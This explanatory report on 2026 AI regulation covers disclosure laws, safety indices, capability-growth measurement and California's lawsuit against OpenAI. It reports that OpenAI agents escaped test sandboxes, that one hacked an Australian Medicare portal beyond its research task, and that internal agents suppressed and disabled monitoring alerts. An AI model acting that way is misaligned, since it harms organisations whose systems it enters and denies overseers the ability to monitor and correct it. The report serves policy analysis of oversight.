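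State lawmakers are pursuing their own rules without waiting for Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. His last attempt died in February's session after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act would override the core of such a law, while Trahan's proposal would set a federal minimum and let Utah keep any stricter provisions.

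## What disclosure has revealed and changed so far

State laws, the European rules and most of the bills in Congress rely on disclosure to make frontier AI safer. For this to work, a developer must report truthfully, someone competent must read the report, that reader must have the power to act on it, and the developer must expect this and take more care as a result. If each of these four steps worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work together only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Disclosure can still help without the last step, for example when a warning lets a victim repair a flaw.

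### What companies reveal

Researchers at Stanford have scored major developers on 100 indicators of what they make public since 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One indicator is whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. Disclosure is easier to measure than truthfulness. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

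The fall is hard to interpret because in 2025 the researchers added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Adding these four companies can't explain the whole fall. If the other nine had averaged 58, all four would have needed to score about zero to bring the average down to 40. Stricter indicators may explain much of the rest, so the figures don't prove that companies now publish less than before.

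Companies are most secretive about their training data and training compute. Since the laws cover models trained above a compute threshold, outsiders often can't check whether a developer has crossed it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices as well as openness. In its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a panel of experts gives nine companies American university grades based on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall result and three of the areas. "Existential safety" measures preparation for extreme risks from much more capable AI.

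| Company | Score | Overall grade, winter 2025 → summer 2026 | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ → C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ → C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C → C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D → D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D → D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- → D- | D | D- | F |
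| xAI | 0.65 | D → F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D → F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | not graded → F | D- | F | F |

Every company scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety, so a company can evidently be fairly open about its practices while experts think those practices are poor. The letter grades make some changes look larger than they are, though. For example, OpenAI's score of 2.28 is only just below the 2.3 that earns a C+.

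eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use. The panel also depends heavily on what companies choose to show it, so a careful but secretive company would probably get a lower grade than it deserves. On system cards, the evidence points the same way as the framework grades. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the STREAM reporting standard, found that developers' accounts of their tests frequently leave out basic facts about method.

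### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 made large developers' safety frameworks binding in January 2026. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for extra protection against misconduct by a model at that level, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without that protection.

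Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the protections only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had explained this reading in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. It judged from indirect tests and expert opinion that the model lacked such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

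Disclosure worked well up to this point, because OpenAI had published both its rule and its interpretation of the rule, and outsiders compared the two within days. But SB 53 lets only the Attorney General seek penalties, and his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any outcome since.

The case also shows how hard it would be to enforce a company's own promises. The state would have to prove what OpenAI's framework required, but OpenAI wrote the framework and can say what it meant. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

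### Reports nobody can count, and a lawsuit

The public can't know how many critical safety incidents companies have reported under SB 53, because the reports are confidential and the Office of Emergency Services won't publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

Much of what the public knows about loss of control therefore comes from voluntary statements. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. OpenAI now claims that every major laboratory has identified the same problem. If so, several companies knew of the problem but hadn't publicly disclosed it, at least until July.

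California's main action against a frontier developer so far has relied on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the state was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly. Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

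According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

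The state wants an order that would change how OpenAI works, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, one for each time OpenAI reportedly told the state it had lost control of agents in testing, the penalties for the two named defendants would total $400,000. A court might instead count the number of people misled, which could produce a much larger figure. The order and the return of profits matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

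The lawsuit is evidence that people who read disclosures can act on them, but much of the information came from an investigation, and the state says that information is still incomplete. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions" about the attacks. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

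One item in the complaint may come closer to SB 53's definition of a reportable incident than the Hugging Face breach. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents deceived OpenAI to do this, the episode might fit the law's deception category, but whether OpenAI filed a report is confidential.

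California seems to be getting better at understanding the disclosures it receives. Bonta's office is building its own AI expertise through an oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie study of SB 53, now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

### The Medicare portal

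On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

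Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November show where the time went, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports.

| Period | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 |
| Until OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

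OpenAI found the case while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, so its delay in finding it is understandable. Its delay in warning the government is harder to excuse, because the portal still had a flaw that let an outsider run commands on the server. OpenAI sent the warning to an inbox for tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of that inbox, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also ordered an inquiry into why government systems had missed the breach.

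Nobody at the government agency, Services Australia, noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until 19 September. Services Australia's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Governments can have reasons to delay disclosure too, and it is sensible to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed.

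The incident would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident in California. The agent didn't steal model weights, nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic, so only the deception category could apply. That category covers a model deceiving its developer, but this agent got past a government website's protections. The published accounts don't suggest that it also deceived OpenAI to avoid monitoring.

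Even a broader definition would have done little to help Australia. The incident was discovered on 12 August, so California's 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But OpenAI would have sent that report to Californian officials, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to warn the organisation its model has attacked. California has long required hacked companies to disclose breaches of personal data, but KQED notes that AI developers have no such public duty when their models do the hacking.

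### Changes that followed and changes it caused

Many things changed after these disclosures, but some would have changed anyway. For example, OpenAI strengthened its test environments after the Hugging Face breach. It would have had strong reasons to do that without publishing anything, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it first.

The clearest example of disclosure leading to action is OpenAI's announcement, which prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. Anthropic found three intrusions that might have stayed hidden for much longer without the announcement.

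Transparency indices may also have made companies more open. The eight developers scored in both of the first two rounds of Stanford's index gained an average of 19 points on the same indicators, though OpenAI gained only one. In the first round, researchers searched for public information, while in the second, developers submitted reports that could include facts they had never published. Some of the gain reflects this better way of collecting information, but asking the companies did make new facts public. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) also reports that five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in late 2025.

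Neither index shows that the companies' conduct improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

Disclosure's influence on policy is easier to trace. In July Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he was calling its failure to cover OpenAI's breach a mistake. On 18 September Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and how to require a kill switch. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) describes this as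 a response to public alarm, to which the hackings and a departing Anthropic researcher's warning had contributed.

OpenAI also changed its position. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but in August 2026 proposed amending it to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That motive is plausible, but the proposal does address the kind of failure OpenAI had just had.

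Australia's government has set up a taskforce and a rapid review since the Medicare breach. It was already planning an AI safety law, which it wants to introduce in 2027, and the breach gave it another argument for that law.

### Evidence for later rules, or a reward for silence?

Defenders of SB 53 can say that it is too early to look for safer behaviour, because the law's first purpose is to collect evidence. The legislature wrote in its findings of building a "robust and transparent evidence environment". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that the evidence gathered under "trust but verify" lets later laws respond to real problems. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and want California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

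The past year supports part of this defence. Incidents exposed a specific gap in the law, and within weeks officials were working on amendments. But the evidence for the gap came mostly from Hugging Face, companies' voluntary statements and the Attorney General's investigation. Officials may also have learned something from SB 53's confidential reports, but the public has no way to know. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as conceding that the bill "does a little, not enough".

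One objection to disclosure laws is that they can reward companies for saying less. They can give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and can discourage candour about failures because a company that reports them supplies evidence for its opponents. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own research and its count of more than 80 cases, and OpenAI says the state has singled it out.

A simple comparison shows when silence pays. Let C be the cost to a company of admitting an incident, E the cost if somebody else exposes it, and q the chance of exposure. A company that cares only about cost will admit the incident when:

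q × E > C

If exposure would hurt a company five times as much as admission, self-interest favors disclosure only when the chance of exposure is above 20%. That chance can be low, since Services Australia had missed its own breach for nearly three months and at least two of the victims in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing. Both developers still disclosed these cases, so either they considered more than the harm to themselves or they feared exposure more than these examples suggest. The sample is biased because outsiders mostly hear about the companies that disclosed.

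Lawsuits that draw on a company's own reports raise C, which is a real drawback of California's approach. But companies that report incidents should still be liable, because the people whose systems they entered deserve a remedy. A better response is to require all companies to report every serious loss of control and to penalize those that hide one, which would raise E. Raising q is harder because it takes people inside the company who can see what happened and are free to report it. Illinois's auditors could help from 2028, but the law doesn't clearly require them to look for incidents the company never reported.

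## Whether testing and disclosure can keep pace with capabilities

By the time Illinois's first audits begin in 2028, developers may be working with models far more capable than today's. Pessimists think testing and disclosure will always lag in this way. Their argument has five premises:

1. The capabilities of frontier models grow fast.
2. Tests wear out sooner than testers can replace them.
3. A test result expires when the developer updates the model or releases a new one.
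4. Too few people are qualified to do the testing.
5. The law is slower still.

They conclude that the available evidence and rules will always be based on weaker models than the ones in use, so a dangerous capability could appear before anyone has tested for it or regulated it. The argument depends most on capabilities growing quickly, because developers and governments could tolerate the other delays if growth were slow.

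### Premise 1: capabilities grow fast

The best-known measure of capability growth is METR's 50% time horizon. According to the GreaterWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, it was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026 (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of tasks AI models can complete 80% of the time has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. For its own hacking tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

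Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A rule of thumb in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* equates five points with one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so these rates would mean a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, respectively. This only weakly confirms METR's trend, because the rule of thumb comes from the models METR tested.

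METR's study inside Anthropic suggests that growth has sped up further. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index, the speedup was 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but it considers that share very uncertain.

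This estimate of 1.9 times the baseline pace is very close to Anthropic's AI research threshold, which concerns AI that doubles the pace of progress. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The published numbers don't settle the question. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, and Anthropic's policy uses an earlier baseline than METR did. Even with unusually good access for eleven weeks, METR could not show whether Anthropic was above or below its own threshold.

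Naam accepts that benchmark scores rise quickly but argues that they are weak evidence of how well models do real work. From data that Google and OpenAI published about their own use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

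METR expects some gap between benchmark and real-world performance. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the benchmark tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and that the human times come from people with little prior knowledge of the project. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If real-world ability also doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would put it about 20 months behind. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would predict.

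OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows faster growth at lower success rates. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. This suggests that the length of task they could complete at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months, although staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

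Naam's figures are more reassuring about the full automation of research than about misuse, because a company that leaves an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed nearly every time, while a hacker who can keep retrying does not.

The time horizon also has flaws. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. This makes going from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the earlier growth looks more impressive than it was. The problem matters less for recent models, whose horizons are well beyond 30 minutes.

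**Whether the trend will last.** *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of compute spending. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate research sooner than he previously thought, but thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

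METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about the possible obstacles several times during the study and have little confidence in that conclusion. The evidence for rapid growth so far is strong, at least on well-defined technical tasks, but it supports forecasts of a few months much better than forecasts of several years.

### Premise 2: tests wear out

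In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the larger set was already "nearly saturated". METR later estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

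METR published that warning on 8 May and an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. If the horizon doubled every four months, it grew about 2.8-fold in those six months, when METR had no reliable way to measure the best models. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

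Tests in other fields have also become too easy. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and declared it saturated about 14 months later. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even with a limit on its computing budget.

Replacing a test that is no longer useful gets more expensive as models improve, because METR pays people to attempt most of its tasks. Suppose testers want to time three successful human attempts at each of 50 tasks. At 16 hours an attempt, this takes 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. At 32 hours it takes twice as long, so the cost of timing a new set of the same size doubles each time the horizon doubles.

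Testers can save money by estimating how long tasks take humans instead of measuring it, as AISI does for most of its hacking tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in these human times affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Rough estimates are therefore good enough for following a trend, but not for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

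If AI could design tests, the supply of tests might grow along with the models' abilities. METR asked models to design new evaluations, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 still did better than those of a year ago, moving from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

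AI can't yet reliably build even the tests that people have designed. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 29% of attempts to create environments for training and evaluating models, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. AI can already help produce many variations of a good human idea, as RangeFactory did with simulated networks. But a model that can design good tests of AI research is probably close to doing that research, so AI may become able to help with test design only when it also becomes dangerous.

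A saturated test can still lead to stricter safeguards if developers treat an uninformative result as a warning, as OpenAI did in August when it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. Saturation becomes dangerous when a company treats the lack of a working test as permission to release the model.

### Premise 3: results expire

AISI observes that large jumps in capability don't always require a new release, because a later checkpoint of the same model can change AISI's estimates. Other properties can change in a different direction from capability. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. If he is right, a good result on the older model's behaviour is weak evidence of how the newer one behaves.

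The table shows how much task length would grow between checks at three rates. The two-month rate is hypothetical and would apply if the whole industry sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has.

| Time between checks | Example | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | State summaries of internal-use risk | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
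| 6 months | Updates to an EU Model Report | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | State framework reviews and Illinois audits | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |

A yearly review is enough for a document that sets out who makes decisions and how, but too infrequent for a list of tests and scores, which could be out of date within months. Developers can therefore run cheap automated tests continuously and expensive trials occasionally. Monitoring after release can catch some of the problems that tests missed, but only after harm has begun.

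**Margins based on forecasts.** A developer can also allow for the growth it expects before the next test. If H is the measured time horizon, t the number of months until the next test and d the doubling time in months, the developer should act as if the model has reached a threshold T when:

H × 2^(t/d) ≥ T

Suppose the threshold is 40 hours and the next test is six months away. If the doubling time is seven months, the developer should strengthen its protections when the model reaches about 22 hours. If the doubling time is four months, the developer should do so at about 14 hours, and if two months, at 5 hours.

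Choosing d is difficult because forecasts have been wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports an earlier forecast that the best model would reach a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. If the horizon then doubled every four months, it would reach about 68 hours by December. Even if it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 32 hours.

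Other forecasts have also been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. But some forecasts have been too high. Naam calculates that AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, overestimated by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that models can handle. A cautious developer should therefore use the fastest plausible growth rate and correct it at each test, although this will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

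### Premise 4: too few testers

METR says a single measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks. Its staff set up access to the model, use a small set of tasks to choose suitable software for it, and then run it six times on each task in a larger set. These roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but software breaks and some tasks need fixing. Several people then review runs in which the model may have cheated.

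METR can't measure every important model. When it last updated the list on its tracking page, the models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

Its Anthropic study took four researchers 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take 880 person-weeks a year, or about 19 people working full time. Covering biology, hacking, safeguards and model behaviour in similar depth might take about 100 people. That would be a large team for the small organisations that do this work now, though not for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars. But money alone can't produce experienced testers quickly, and the developers want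 many of the same people. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September, partly through new hires.

Sharing tools can make each tester more productive. METR has replaced its own testing software with Inspect, the open-source system AISI developed. In June AISI announced that it would release parts of the research software behind its evaluations. In May it agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. Additional staff could come from the federal research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors, including MITRE's security engineering centre and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

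The shortage of testers looks easier to solve than the problem of tests becoming less useful over time, provided that governments or companies pay for training now. But more testers would achieve little without access to the models, which still mostly depends on the developers' permission.

### Premise 5: the law is slower still

Governor Newsom signed California's AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and its registration requirement for auditors takes effect on 1 January 2029. In those roughly 28 months, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow 128-fold if it doubled every four months, or 16-fold if it doubled every seven.

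Those figures don't mean the danger would grow 128-fold or even 16-fold. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons to vary greatly between fields. A model that can work on a programming problem for a month may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Harm also depends on whether anyone wants to cause it, whether they can get materials, and how good the defences are. But risk could rise faster than task length, for instance if one more skill let an attacker complete every step of an attack alone.

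The calculation also assumes that growth will continue at the same rate for more than two years, and nobody can know whether it will. AISI calls its fitted curve an imperfect model and says it isn't a prediction.

Governments can also act faster than they first planned. Newsom's later order brought the deadline for California's verification criteria forward to 1 May 2027, less than eight months after he signed AB 1405, enough time for about two doublings at the four-month rate. Some laws can keep up without amendment, such as the EU's state-of-the-art testing duty and the reporting rules that New York's office can extend by regulation.

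Congress faces the evidence dilemma with even less agreement about what to do. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on which core ideas to include in a final bill or whether federal rules should override state ones. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, is more optimistic than she was a year ago, citing greater public interest and pressure from state laws.

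Rules that list particular abilities or scores can be out of date before they take effect. This is less of a problem for duties that depend on an event, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours, or for a power to stop a model that poses an imminent danger. Legislatures can pass these kinds of rules before they know which ability will cause trouble, as long as they define the event broadly enough.

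### Slowing development itself

Another response is to slow the growth of capabilities so that tests and laws can catch up. If task length doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow about 11-fold over 28 months rather than 128-fold.

Short pauses achieve much less by this measure. At a doubling every four months, a two-week delay holds back growth of about 9%, and a six-week delay about 30%. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was useful because the company spent the time adding monitoring and stricter controls.

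Some advocates want more than a pause of a few weeks. A new group, Irreplaceable, is campaigning to halt all frontier development, modeling its strategy on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a halt would give Congress time to write good laws. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Dario Amodei has called for a slower pace across the industry, and OpenAI has proposed using the perplexity of its models in pre-training as a pacing measure. thezvi notes in *AI #196* that METR has offered to help with pacing.

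Any such plan needs a reliable way to tell how fast companies are moving, which raises many of the same measurement problems. Measuring perplexity avoids the need for ever longer tasks but misses some recent gains. A company could also keep improving its internal models while delaying releases. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than the company's published figure of 1.7 because METR included unreleased models.

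Pacing also requires rivals, including Chinese ones, to agree to it, or a government that can force them to. President Trump opposes anything that might hinder the American industry. A company that slows down alone lets less careful competitors take the lead, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge to pause. Delay also makes users wait longer for better models. The case for pacing is strongest just before models reach a dangerous threshold, when a few months of work on safeguards could make a real difference. It is weaker for a permanent slowdown of all development.

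### Disclosure first, binding limits or a false alarm

Several people and companies see transparency as the right first step, despite disagreeing about the danger. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Naam doubts that superintelligence is imminent, yet he calls transparency the most foundational safety policy in AI and criticises Anthropic for redacting METR's best evidence. Supporters of SB 53 also want disclosure to come first.

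Supporters of binding limits reply that the first severe harm may happen before any stricter law passes. Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves. The British parliamentary committee wants a regulator that can stop a release. In a September poll by the AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, which is evidence of public concern but not of support for any particular rule.

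Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls the prediction of a government overthrow by May an outlier even among people who worry about extinction, most of whom expect such dangers to be a few years away. Outside that fairly small community, many of their premises remain hotly contested.

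People who think the risk is overstated usually doubt either that benchmark gains carry over to real work or that AI will keep speeding up its own development. They can hold this view while accepting that current models can do harm, which the hacking incidents make hard to deny. Someone who expects real-world ability to grow slowly can reasonably prefer disclosure now and stricter rules later, but someone who expects fully automated AI research in 2027 would expect those rules to arrive after they are needed.

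More evidence would help both groups judge the pace. One sceptic wrote that METR's published study was "missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.
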